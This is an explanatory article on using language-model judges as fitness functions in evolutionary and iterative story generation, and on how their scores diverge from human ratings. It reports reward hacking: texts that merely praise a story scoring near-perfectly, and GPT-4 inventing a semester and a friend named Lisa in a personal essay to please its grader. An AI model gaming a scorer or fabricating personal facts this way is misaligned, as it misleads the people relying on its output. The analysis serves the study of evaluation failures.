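# Language models as judges in the evolutionary training of story generators, and how their scores diverge from human preferences

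## How a language model replaces human raters when stories are evolved

In evolutionary story generation, a program produces a batch of candidate stories, scores them, keeps the better ones, makes new candidates from those and repeats. The rule that scores each candidate is called the fitness function. It determines which candidates are kept and therefore, over many rounds, what kind of story the program produces.

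In engineering, a fitness function is often easy to write down, such as how fast a program runs or how much load a bridge carries. Nobody has managed to write one down for a good story, so for a long time researchers relied on human raters, which is slow and expensive. Since about 2023, they have had the cheaper option of prompting a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, to read and judge each candidate story. A model in this role is called an LLM judge, and it is "off-the-shelf" if it has had no special training for the task. The search then favours whatever the judge rates highly, which may differ from what readers like.

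### The evolutionary loop

*A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation* (2021), a survey of story-writing programs, describes the simplest form of the evolutionary loop. The program starts with a population of stories, which it may generate at random, receive from the user or take from an existing collection. It evaluates each story, then selects a subset, trying to keep good stories and some variety. It makes new stories from this subset by mutation (changing part of one story) or crossover (combining parts of two). The cycle stops when a story is good enough or after a fixed number of rounds, called generations.

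Before language models, each of these steps was fairly mechanical. The survey describes a system by McIntyre and Lapata that took a sentence such as "the princess loves the prince", looked up what princesses and princes tend to do in a large corpus of stories, and merged the two sets of events into a graph of possible plots, which supplied the starting population. Crossover joined the opening of one story to the ending of another. Mutation reordered sentences or swapped a word for another of the same part of speech. The fitness function scored stories for coherence but not for whether anyone would enjoy them. A story's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its score, so weak stories were sometimes selected, which helps a search escape from a dead end.

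*StorySpark* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) runs the same loop with a language model doing nearly all the work. It evolves story premises, which are short summaries that a writer or another model can develop into a full story. Each premise has five parts, built in turn: background, persona, event, ending and twist. For the background, the model proposes six candidates, then expands the pool to 18 by rewriting an existing candidate about 70% of the time and combining two otherwise. Because a fragment is hard to judge alone, the model first turns each candidate into a readable partial premise. An LLM judge then scores that premise for fascination, completeness and originality, and adds comments. The model uses these comments in the next rewrite, so mutation here is closer to revising from an editor's notes than to making a random change.

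Selection compares the three scores separately. One candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one, so an average idea cannot beat a strange one that scores higher on any of them. Six backgrounds go forward, each with its own pool of personas, and the branching continues in the same way through to the twist. At each stage from the personas on, every surviving branch is guaranteed some places, and the branches compete for the rest.

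The published settings work out to 288 finished premises per theme and about 1,900 separate scorings along the way, or some 26,000 scorings across the study's 14 genres. In the human evaluation at the end, four annotators judged 80 premises. The practical reason to use an LLM judge is that evolving the stories takes far more scorings than a human evaluation of that size can supply.

### Texts, prompts and weights

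The thing that evolves may be the text, the prompt that produces the text, or the weights of the model that writes it.

*StorySpark* and *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) both evolve texts. The latter puts a few existing stories into a prompt and has the model write a similar one. Its search algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the best text found of each kind. Such a run produces a collection of stories and leaves the model that wrote them unchanged.

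A search can instead evolve the prompt. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) does this with a prompt made of numbers instead of words. The prompt consists of eight artificial "tokens" of 4,096 numbers each, placed in front of the task. These roughly 32,000 numbers steer a frozen model with 70 billion parameters. Mutation adds a little random noise to the prompt, and crossover takes a weighted average of two prompts. Each survivor is a text together with the prompt that produced it. For creative writing, the fitness is a weighted sum of three GPT-4 scores, with weights of 0.4 for coherence and 0.3 each for fluency and relevance. Guo and colleagues checked the scores against 300 human annotations and found a high rank correlation of 0.84, but none of the three scores measures how much readers enjoy the text.

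The weights are the numbers inside the model. Evolving them directly is possible in principle, and Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which genetic algorithms evolved networks with over four million parameters. A modern story generator has thousands of times as many. Researchers who want to change the weights usually use reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning uses the same score, called the reward. The generator writes stories, the judge scores them, and a training step adjusts the generator's weights to make text like the high-scoring stories more probable and text like the low-scoring ones less so. No stories carry over from round to round, but the judge's scores still drive the changes. The reward may come from a prompted LLM judge or from a reward model, a model trained on preference data to output a score or a choice. *EvolvR* (2025) has an evaluator that scores pairs of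 stories and a generator that learns by reinforcement. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a judge prompt for stories of about 1,000 words. It requires Claude Opus 4.1 to write a detailed critique before giving a score, calibrated so that even a difference of one or two points is meaningful. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) surveyed work that draws on narrative theory and found that story generation there relied almost entirely on prompting, with no established reinforcement learning method.

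A judge's mistakes can spread further when evolution changes the generator's weights than when it changes only individual texts. An editor can discard a bad text that the judge overrated, but a mistake trained into the weights can turn up in every story the generator writes afterwards.

### When people supplied the fitness

The older solution is interactive evolutionary computation, in which a person takes the place of the fitness function. It suits any goal that people can recognise but cannot put into a formula. The classic example is the biologist Richard Dawkins's Biomorphs, small figures on a screen that evolve as the user repeatedly picks which ones breed. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), published in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, surveys the method.

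Relying on human raters limits evolution because it takes many generations, and *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) notes that users tire after relatively few. Researchers tried letting one user continue from another's results, or narrowing the search to one class of images so that fewer rounds were needed. These measures reduce the number of judgments each person makes, but people still have to do the judging.

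Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, used both human and machine selection to evolve virtual soft-bodied creatures rather than stories. Judges chose which of two creatures moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". Nine students each made 600 choices, 30 per generation for 20 generations. They found the task interesting, but most felt burdened by it, and they tended to end up more tired and less focused. A small vision-language model (an LLM that also takes images) ran on a single graphics card, completing five runs of 50 generations for each of five words.

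Human raters need much more time to compare stories than pictures. They can compare two strips of pictures in seconds, but a 1,000-word story takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so 600 choices between two such stories would take around 80 hours.

On identical pairs from the first generation, the model and the students chose the same creature 43% of the time for "adorably", 56% for "solemnly" and 62% for "weirdly". With 90 choices per word, chance typically shifts each figure by about five points either way, so only the agreement on "weirdly" was clearly better than chance. The populations still ended up looking broadly alike. Weak agreement on single choices can add up over many rounds, although three runs per word are little evidence for that. For "solemnly", people's choices produced dense, nearly solid squares, while the model's often produced squares with holes in them.

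In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) made an early case for replacing human story raters with language models. They gave language models and three English teachers the same instructions and questions, and had both rate 200 stories written by humans and 200 by GPT-2, a weak model even then, on a scale of 1 to 5. The teachers rated the human stories higher, as did ChatGPT and another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Two weaker models showed no clear preference.

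Telling human writers from GPT-2 on average is an easy test, however. An evolutionary loop has to choose between individual stories, often similar ones, and there the results were much weaker. Chiang and Lee compared the teachers' ratings with those of text-davinci-003 story by story, using Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, tau is twice the share of story pairs in which the judge and human readers pick the same story, minus one. The values ran from 0.12 to 0.43, which means agreement on 56% to about 72% of pairs. For likability, the question closest to enjoyment, agreement was about 60%, partly because the teachers barely agreed with one another about it either. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) also reported its favorable result for whole systems, finding that LLM ratings beat other automatic measures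 at comparing one story generator with another. Models have improved a great deal since, but a judge can still be right about which generator is better on average and unreliable about which of two stories should survive.

### Three forms of verdict

A language model judge usually outputs a rating, a choice between two texts, or the probability that it answers "yes" to a question about quality.

Ratings need the fewest model calls, one per story, and a program can compare them across generations. But the scores tend to cluster. In *StorySpark*, four ways of generating premises with an LLM had average fascination scores between 86.9 and 87.8 out of 100, so selection can depend on tiny differences. Different judges also use the same scale differently. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, text-davinci-003 gave the human-written stories 3.99 out of 5 for likability, while ChatGPT gave the same stories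 2.44.

Asking a model to choose between two texts avoids having to interpret a score such as 87. Miyazaki and colleagues used choices because they thought it too hard to assign absolute scores to a quality as vague as how adorably a creature moves. The main problem is that a model may favour whichever option appears in a certain position. They therefore showed each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and accepted a result only when the same creature won both times. This method can require many comparisons, since comparing every possible pair of 16 stories takes 120, or 240 with the swap.

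The "yes" method uses the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next word before it outputs one. Bradley and colleagues ask the model whether a text is a high-quality example of what the prompt requested, and use the logarithm of the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. The score is graded, so two stories that would both get a "yes" can still receive different scores. The method requires access to the model's probabilities.

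Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, use yes-or-no answers differently. One model breaks the user's request into specific requirements, the judge marks each as met or unmet, and the fitness is the share met. They present this as an automated version of interactive evolution, with the judge completely replacing the fitness function, and test it on software, charts and following complex instructions. They use the checklist to steady the judge, because they worry that evolution will otherwise produce solutions that merely cater to its biases. A story's ending is harder to break into requirements than a chart, which can easily be checked for a title.

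### The proxy gap

The judge's verdict, whatever its form, is a measurable proxy for what readers would say. The proxy gap is how much more the judge's score has risen than human ratings have under the same optimisation. A simple model illustrates how large a gap to expect even when nothing has gone badly wrong, though real scores will not follow it exactly.

Each story has a judge score J and a human score H, the average rating from a large panel of readers. We standardise both scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the generator's initial stories. We assume that they are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two) with correlation r.

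Pairwise agreement then determines r. Take two stories at random. The judge and the readers pick the same one when the difference in J and the difference in H have the same sign. Those differences also have correlation r, and for normal variables the chance of matching signs is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Agreement is 50% when r = 0 and 100% when r = 1. Solving for r gives r = sin(π × (agreement − 1/2)). A judge trained on readers' choices has reached 73% agreement, which corresponds to r ≈ 0.66.

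In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n stories and only the one with the highest judge score is kept. This amounts to a single generation of evolution with very strict selection. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so with 16 stories J rises by 1.77. The expected human score of a story with judge score J is r × J, so H rises by 0.66 × 1.77, or about 1.17, which leaves a proxy gap of 0.60. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of stories, with r held at 0.66.

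| Stories to choose from | Rise in J | Rise in H | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.14 | 1.10 |

The gap keeps widening, but H keeps rising too. This is shrinkage, meaning that readers get only part of the improvement in the judge's score. A top-scoring story is usually good, but the judge has usually overrated it too, because picking the highest score selects for both quality and upward error. With a worse judge, H rises less. At 60% agreement, roughly what Chiang and Lee's likability figures imply, r is about 0.31, and picking the top-scoring story of 16 raises H by only 0.55.

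Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same shrinkage for a proxy that equals the true score plus independent noise. Selection then acts on quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If both are normally distributed and the proxy has no other flaw, the true score must keep rising with the proxy. In their experiments, where a large reward model stood in for human opinion, the true score rose and then fell. Shrinkage alone cannot cause that fall, which is an example of overoptimisation, meaning that a proxy is optimised so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

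### When shrinkage turns into decline

In the model, human quality falls only if the relation between J and H changes as the search reaches unfamiliar text. Gao and colleagues suspect that this happened in their own case, and give length as an example. A scorer trained on data in which longer answers were always better will keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure. It calls ordinary shrinkage regressional Goodhart, and gives the example of a basketball team chosen only for height. Such a team will probably be good, but its skill will be less exceptional than its height.

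The distribution of the judge's errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. With long tails, heavy optimisation of the measure can become useless for the goal or even harmful. The table assumes a bell curve, which makes huge errors extremely rare and so favours the judge. If one text in ten thousand gets a very high score for no good reason, a long enough search will tend to find it.

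Evolution is especially vulnerable to this problem because r describes the stories that the generator wrote at the start. Each generation descends from the winners of the one before, so by the fiftieth the stories may look nothing like those on which the judge was checked. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this point. The term generally means raising the score by exploiting an error in the scorer instead of doing the task better. The paper offers a testable version, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a "base policy", here the generator before optimisation. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that base policy. By this standard, a story generator whose judge score has risen sharply while reader ratings have risen slightly has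 a proxy gap but has not hacked the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) extends this work by training against the worst proxy that would still show the given correlation.

Measuring the correlation between the judge's scores and readers' ratings again after training can fail to reveal reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports reward hacking in simulated environments where proxy and true reward remained clearly correlated, though somewhat less so for the trained model than for an early version of it. The same could happen with stories. If every story in generation 50 has picked up the same overwrought style, which the judge likes and readers don't, judge and readers may still agree about which stories in that generation are better, even though the average reader rating is lower than at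 the start. Detecting this requires human ratings of early and late stories on a common scale.

*StorySpark* allows a rough comparison of premises made with and without evolutionary search, because one of its baselines, MoPS, assembles premises from the same kinds of parts but doesn't evolve them. Both the judge and the human raters found the evolved premises more original. The judge's average was 83.4 out of 100, against 77.8 for MoPS, and the human average was 3.12 out of 5, against 2.66. The judge and the raters disagreed about fascination. The judge scored the evolved premises higher, at 87.78 against 87.09, a difference of about half a standard deviation on its scale, while the human raters scored them lower, at 2.70 against 2.90. The raters also found premises from a Reddit writing forum slightly more fascinating than the evolved ones, at 2.81, although the judge had scored the forum's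 premises more than five points lower. Yang and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.2, rescore the premises, and it also ranked *StorySpark* first overall. This makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of the first judge, but it doesn't rule out errors that LLM judges share. Twenty premises per method and four annotators are too few to establish whether evolutionary search really made the premises less fascinating.

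## Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback, checked by human annotators

Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF) evolves very short stories using a language model's scores. Bradley and colleagues developed the method in 2023 and published it at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. They also had people rate a sample of the texts without knowing which method had produced each one. The study's appendix lists the judge's score and the human rating for every text in the sample, so readers can see where the two disagreed.

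Both models came from the German company Aleph Alpha. The generator had 13 billion parameters. The judge had 70 billion and was further trained to follow instructions, but it was weak by today's standards. It scored 58% on a test of whether one statement follows from another, where guessing gets about a third of the answers right.

### A grid of stories

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring texts tends to end up with many versions of the same text. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, avoids this by sorting candidates into the cells of a grid and keeping only the best candidate in each cell. The search ends with a collection of good solutions of different kinds, hence the name "quality-diversity".

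The main task was to write a short story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician. One version of the grid was a row of 20 cells from horror to romance, and another ran from tragic to happy endings. A third combined genre and ending in a square of 100 cells. Bradley and colleagues also set a simpler task, writing opinion pieces about eating vegetables and plant-based foods, with 20 cells from negative to positive.

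The LLM judge scored the stories and also sorted them into cells. For genre, it had to answer "horror" or "romance", and the probabilities of the two answers determined the story's cell. These probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, so the cells were narrow at the ends of the row and wide in the middle. Each outermost cell covered half a percentage point, and the two middle cells together covered 20% to 80%.

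Suppose a new story scores 0.97 for quality and the judge gives "romance" a probability of 93%. The story belongs in the cell for 90% to 95%. If that cell is empty or holds a story that scored 0.95, the new story goes in. If the cell holds a story that scored 0.98, the program discards the new one, even if it scored higher than every horror story in the grid. Because the program compares stories only within a cell, a mediocre horror story can stay in the grid and later be used to produce a better one.

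### Making new stories and scoring them

The program produced new texts by few-shot prompting, which means showing the generator a few examples. It took three stories from the grid and introduced each one as a random example of a story about a spy and a politician. The generator then added another story of at most 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. This resembles crossover more than mutation, since the new story can take its characters from one example and its plot from another. The grid was empty at the start, so the first 50 iterations used three "seed texts", which were short examples written by people.

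The judge was then asked whether the text contained a high-quality short story about the two characters. Its instructions described such a story as having good flow and an interesting plot, and avoiding repetition, titles and web addresses. The study reports fitness on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.99 means the judge gave "yes" a probability of 99%.

For the opinion pieces, the question about quality covered only whether the text was closely related to the topic, not how well it was written. The human ratings later suggested that this omission mattered.

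### The gains by the judge's own standard

Bradley and colleagues compared QDAIF with four simpler methods. The first always used the same prompt, with the seed texts in a fixed order, and the second shuffled the seed texts. The third, random search, added every new text to the pool of possible examples. The fourth, quality-only search, kept the 100 highest-scoring texts as examples and ignored variety.

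Each method ran for 2,000 iterations, producing one text per iteration, although the listed settings give 5,000 for the square grid. The researchers repeated every run with five random seeds, which fix a program's random choices and are unrelated to the seed texts. To compare the methods, they sorted all the texts into the same grid and added up the best score in each cell. This sum, the QD score, can reach 20 for a row of cells and 100 for the square grid.

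QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all four simpler methods on the opinion task and on every version of the story task. In one set of runs on the square grid, it averaged about 84 out of 100. A method can raise its QD score by filling more cells or by filling them with better texts, but the judge assigns both a text's cell and its quality rating. A high QD score therefore shows only that the search did well as measured by the judge.

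Another experiment used GPT-4 to both write and judge poems, on a grid of five genres by five tones. QDAIF reached a QD score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 from simply asking GPT-4 for 200 award-winning poems. GPT-4's ratings of the same poem never differed by more than one point out of ten, but this consistency does not mean the ratings were right. Bradley and colleagues noticed that higher-rated poems tended to be longer. Among the published examples, a limerick with the usual single stanza got 7 out of 10, while one with five stanzas got 9. The study has no human ratings of the poems, so it does not show whether readers also preferred the longer ones.

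### The human ratings

The human study covered 28 experiments, with five texts from each, taken from cells spread along the grid. Two people read each of the 140 texts, giving 280 annotations. Where a method had five runs, the texts came from the run with the median QD score. The six annotators were co-authors of the paper and selected colleagues. They rated each text from 1 to 5, considering flow, plot, repetition and fit to the topic, and then labelled it as, for example, horror, romance or neither.

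Two annotators' ratings of the same text differed by 0.9 points on average, by two points in 15% of cases and by three in 5%. The annotators chose the same label 73% of the time, and the judge agreed with an individual annotator just as often. When both annotators chose the same label, the judge matched it 82% of the time, or 95% if the label was not neutral. This suggests that the judge could sort stories by type about as well as a person.

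The table compares the quality of texts from QDAIF and the four simpler methods, using 15 texts per method, five each from the opinion, genre and ending tasks. The judge's averages come from the individual scores in the appendix. The human QD score is the sum of the average human ratings in each of the three categories, divided by the maximum of 15, so a set of texts scores higher when readers find it both good and varied.

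| Method | Judge's average (0–1) | Human average (1–5) | Human QD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 0.953 | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Shuffled prompt | 0.870 | 3.50 | 0.696 |
| Random search | 0.855 | 3.30 | 0.606 |
| Quality-only search | 0.923 | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| QDAIF | 0.982 | 3.90 | 0.772 |

The judge's scores and the readers' ratings put nine of the ten pairs of methods in the same order. The exception is the top pair, where the judge scored the QDAIF texts higher than those from the fixed prompt, while the readers rated them slightly lower on average. QDAIF's clear lead under the judge almost disappears on the human QD score.

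The fixed prompt also involved selection, because its texts were the highest-scoring ones in their cells out of 2,000 attempts, a kind of best-of-n sampling. The comparison is therefore between selecting once and selecting repeatedly, with each round building on the last.

Repeated selection raised the judge's average score for both kinds of writing, but it raised the human average only for stories. For the opinion pieces, the judge's average rose from 0.957 with the fixed prompt to 0.997 with QDAIF, while the human average fell from a perfect 5.0 to 3.2. For the stories, the judge's average rose from 0.951 to 0.974 and the human average from 3.70 to 4.25.

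The likely reason is the wording of the question put to the judge. The opinion piece with the highest score, 0.999, repeats one sentence about preferring vegetables to meat at a restaurant in three versions. It stays on topic and gives a reason, which is all the judge's question required, but readers gave it only 2.5. The question about stories, by contrast, explicitly ruled out repetition and called for an interesting plot. With five opinion pieces and ten stories per method, this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with selection improving only the qualities the question described.

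QD scores and reader ratings also ranked generators of different sizes differently. On the genre task, the largest of the three generators, with 70 billion parameters, ended with the lowest QD score, but readers gave its stories the highest average rating, 4.03, against 3.60 for 30 billion parameters and 3.43 for 13 billion. Empty cells also lower a QD score, so the judge did not necessarily score the individual stories lower.

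### Texts that announce what they are

The clearest failure came from an early version of the project, which Bradley and colleagues described in a blog post in May 2023. They evolved reviews of the film *Die Hard* and scored them using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, instead of a judge's "yes". A review scored well if its embedding was close to that of the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". By iteration 500, the text in the cell for the most positive reviews was "This is review for the movie Die Hard."

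A sentence that merely repeats the phrase matches it more closely than any real review could be expected to. The search had found a text that scored nearly perfectly on the fitness function but was useless as a review.

Bradley and colleagues later compared embedding-based scores with the LLM judge on the opinion task, running four versions of the search with each. Readers preferred the texts selected by the judge in all four comparisons, with an average rating of 3.2 for the judge and 1.9 for embeddings. Seven of the 20 texts from the embedding runs had a similarity score above 0.9, and both readers gave all seven the lowest possible rating. A typical example reads "Random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods." The other 13 texts averaged 2.3. The highest-rated, a plain statement that eating more vegetables is fantastic, got a 4 with a similarity of only 0.74.

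An LLM judge is harder to fool in this way, but it can be fooled. Some QDAIF runs used no hand-written seed texts and started from what the generator produced when given only the introductory line. In the genre task, four of the five texts sampled from such a run described a story and praised it. One names the two characters and continues, "The story is well written and has a lot of suspense." Another recommends the story to friends who like spy fiction. The judge scored these four texts between 0.977 and 0.998, while every reader gave them a 1.

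These texts contain the words one would expect to find near a good story, including the names of the qualities the judge was asked about, but they don't tell a story. The *Die Hard* sentence exploited an embedding model in much the same way, by naming what it was supposed to be.

In other runs without seed texts, the judge gave high scores to some stories that contained titles or repetition, despite instructions to penalise both. In one run, all five sampled stories opened with the title and author of John le Carré's novel *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, and the judge scored them between 0.977 and 0.996. Another text stated twice, in identical words, that a foreign spy was blackmailing a politician's son. The judge gave it 0.998, while readers gave it a 2.

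### Whether the highest scores show reward hacking

Bradley and colleagues found that the judge's scores stopped tracking human ratings of quality above 0.995, and they suspected reward hacking. The table groups the 120 texts that the LLM judge scored and leaves out the 20 from the embedding runs. It separates runs that started from seed texts, including all the simpler methods, from runs that did not. The number of texts is in brackets.

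| Judge's score | Human average, all texts | With seed texts | Without seed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 2.74 (19) | 2.74 (17) | 2.75 (2) |
| 0.9 to below 0.985 | 3.77 (45) | 3.94 (39) | 2.67 (6) |
| 0.985 to below 0.995 | 3.83 (38) | 4.08 (26) | 3.29 (12) |
| 0.995 and above | 2.28 (18) | 3.31 (8) | 1.45 (10) |

A weak correlation among the highest scores would not be enough to show hacking. Correlations shrink whenever one looks at only a narrow range of one of the variables, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. Take the earlier model of the judge's score J and the human score H, again with r at 0.66, and keep only the top 10% of texts by J. The standard deviation of J among those texts, s, falls from 1 to 0.41. The correlation between J and H among them is then

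r′ = r × s / √(1 − r² + r² × s²) ≈ 0.34

The correlation has roughly halved because the differences in J have become small while the other influences on H are as large as before. The judge has not changed, and no text has gained from a scoring error.

Range restriction weakens the correlation, however, without changing the slope of the regression line. In the model, an increase of one standard deviation in J goes with an average increase of 0.66 standard deviations in H, in the top 10% as everywhere else. The texts with the highest judge scores should therefore still have the highest average human rating, but in the actual data they have the lowest. The average drops by about a point and a half between the last two rows of the table, which range restriction alone would not produce.

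Another possible explanation is that scores crowd together near the ceiling. A probability cannot exceed 1, and scores of 0.996 and 0.998 may differ for reasons unrelated to quality. Human ratings also have a ceiling, at 5. Both effects could flatten the curve, and may have done so between 0.9 and 0.995, where the average human rating hardly changes. But if differences at the top were pure noise, the texts above 0.995 would be about as good as those just below. Stretching out the crowded end of the scale would not help, because the texts would stay in the same order.

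The small sample is a more serious problem. The 18 texts in the top group come from only eight runs, and texts from the same run tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than 18 independent texts would. The top group's averages for each run range from 1 to 5, and seven of the eight are below 3.83, the average for the group just under 0.995. A single bad run is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but its true size could be quite different from the measured one.

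Readers generally disliked texts from runs without seed texts, and these make up 10 of the 18 texts in the top group, compared with 12 of 38 in the group below. This accounts for part of the drop, but the average also falls within each kind of run, from 4.08 to 3.31 with seed texts and from 3.29 to 1.45 without them.

Even this comparison mixes stories with opinion pieces. Six of the eight top-scoring texts from seeded runs are opinion pieces, which the judge scored only for relevance. Their modest ratings from readers show that relevance is a poor measure of quality when maximized, which is a flaw more in the question the judge was asked than in its answers. Readers gave the other two texts, both stories, a 3 and a 5, but two stories are far too few to show a trend.

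Almost all the evidence that the judge's errors inflated the highest scores for stories comes from the runs without seed texts. Six stories from these runs scored 0.995 or more, with an average human rating of 1.3, and they include three of the texts that merely praise a story. The texts are better evidence here than the curve, because anyone can read them and see what the judge got wrong.

The middle of the table shows that readers considered texts scoring between 0.985 and 0.995 hardly better than those scoring between 0.9 and 0.985. Pushing scores higher still carried a risk, so it may be safer to use such a judge to reject bad texts than to pick the best one. Bradley and colleagues tried a similar filter in additional comparison runs, where any text scoring above 0.8 could serve as an example if it was also different enough from the others. They chose 0.8 because readers had generally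 rated texts at that level well. QDAIF still had better QD scores overall, but no human readers compared the two approaches.

### What the seed texts changed

The runs with and without seed texts used the same generator, judge and search algorithm for the same number of iterations. The judge gave the sampled texts almost identical average scores, 0.982 with seed texts and 0.984 without. The average human rating, however, was 3.90 with seed texts and 2.23 without, and the human QD score was 0.772 with them and 0.383 without.

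This is stronger evidence of a systematic fault in the judge than the drop at the top of the scale, because it does not depend on selecting the highest scores. If the judge's errors were unrelated from one text to the next, they would largely cancel out over 15 texts, and readers would give similar ratings to two groups with the same average score. A difference of 1.7 points suggests that the texts within a run shared features that the judge overrated. A search that uses high-scoring texts as examples for the next round tends to spread such features.

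The result also held on average for a more gradual method that Bradley and colleagues tried, which replaced only one of the three examples in a prompt at a time. Readers gave its texts an average of 3.80 with seed texts and 2.80 without. Across the two methods and three tasks, the seeded run had the higher human rating in five of six comparisons. The exception was the gradual method on the opinion task, where the run without seed texts got 4.3 and the seeded one 3.7. Each of these figures is based on a single run and five texts, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any one comparison.

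It is less clear whether the search made the unseeded texts worse or merely failed to improve them. Without examples to follow, the generator produced book titles and web addresses from the beginning. In one genre run, a text opening with a book title scored 0.977 at iteration 53, and another scored 0.996 at iteration 503. In that run, selection preserved an early fault while the score rose. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires quality as judged by humans to fall below its starting level, but the study cannot show whether this happened because readers rated only texts from the end of each run.

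Seed texts bring human judgment into the process with little effort. Three short examples show the generator what a story should look like before the judge has scored anything, so the search begins with the kind of text the judge can assess reasonably well. However, the results may stay too close to the examples. With the fixed prompt, the generator reused characters' names from the seed texts and sometimes copied whole passages.

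The benefit can also fade as the search moves away from its starting point. In the opinion task, a seeded run produced ordinary first-person opinions in its early iterations. At iteration 501, one of its texts kept repeating that vegetables are better for you than meat, and the judge gave it 0.852. The next text started sentence after sentence with the writer's plan to eat vegetables and scored 0.953.

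## Repeated revision under a model's grade

In QDAIF, the judge only scored finished stories, and the search used the scores to decide which to keep. A judge can also shape a text through comments, as in *StorySpark*. In a revision loop, one model writes a draft, another grades it and suggests changes, and the first rewrites it in response. The cycle repeats without changing either model's weights.

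### Essays graded by a model and by people

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran such a loop on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications, and had human graders score every draft. The same model served as author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models.

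The rubric had four items: style, depth of reflection, detail, and conventions such as grammar and punctuation. The judge scored each item out of 10, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. After five rounds, each essay had six versions. Three native English speakers with a humanities background graded each version using the same rubric, and no grader saw two versions from the same run. Because the graders and the judge used the same rubric, different criteria cannot explain a gap between their scores.

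Each revision replaced the previous draft even if it scored lower, so the loop had no selection and the judge affected the essays only through the feedback the author received.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two agreed closely only on conventions, such as grammar, where both kept rising. The judge was least reliable on style, depth and detail, which matter most in fiction. Human scores on these items stopped improving after one round or fell in later ones.

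The GPT-4 judge also scored the revised essays higher than people did, but the human scores rose towards the end and the gap narrowed. This may mean stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Pan and colleagues define reward hacking as any significant divergence between the two scores. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which quality must end up below its starting level. A fall in quality in the last round does not show that this happened, because the essays may still have been better than the originals.

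In one of two published runs, GPT-4 revised an essay on happiness that began "Everyone longs to be happy." The final version opened with a sentence about "the grand waltz of life" and the pursuit of an "elusive butterfly". The judge had asked for personal examples, so GPT-4 invented a hard semester at college and a friend called Lisa. The judge raised its style score from 6 to 10 and repeatedly praised the butterfly and the anecdotes. The rubric mentions metaphoric language in its description of top marks for detail, but no item covers whether a personal essay is true.

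In the other run, GPT-3.5 revised an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. The fourth revision dropped the original's closing joke about the team's finish in the top three and added a passage about the writer's leadership philosophy. The third revision had been identical to the second, although GPT-3.5 had been told to edit the essay and not just copy it. The judge still gave the third revision a lower score for detail (7, down from 9) and for depth (8, down from 9), so some of the movement in a judge's scores is noise.

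### What the author and judge could see

Pan and colleagues also gave the author and the judge either one or three previous rounds of the conversation, testing all four combinations. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones when both roles received the same number of rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the roles received different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant.

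The length of the history alone does not explain this. When the author saw three rounds and the judge saw one, they had more context in total than when both saw one, yet the gap was smaller. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same history misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly scores as improvements. The evidence for this is limited because each combination had only 23 runs, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not prove that the settings differ.

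A further comparison used an "offline" judge, a copy of the same model that was given each essay on its own, as the human graders were. For GPT-3.5, the offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. The inflation therefore seems to have come from grading with the conversation in context, and not simply from a bias toward the model's own prose. Scoring every draft in a new conversation is an easy precaution.

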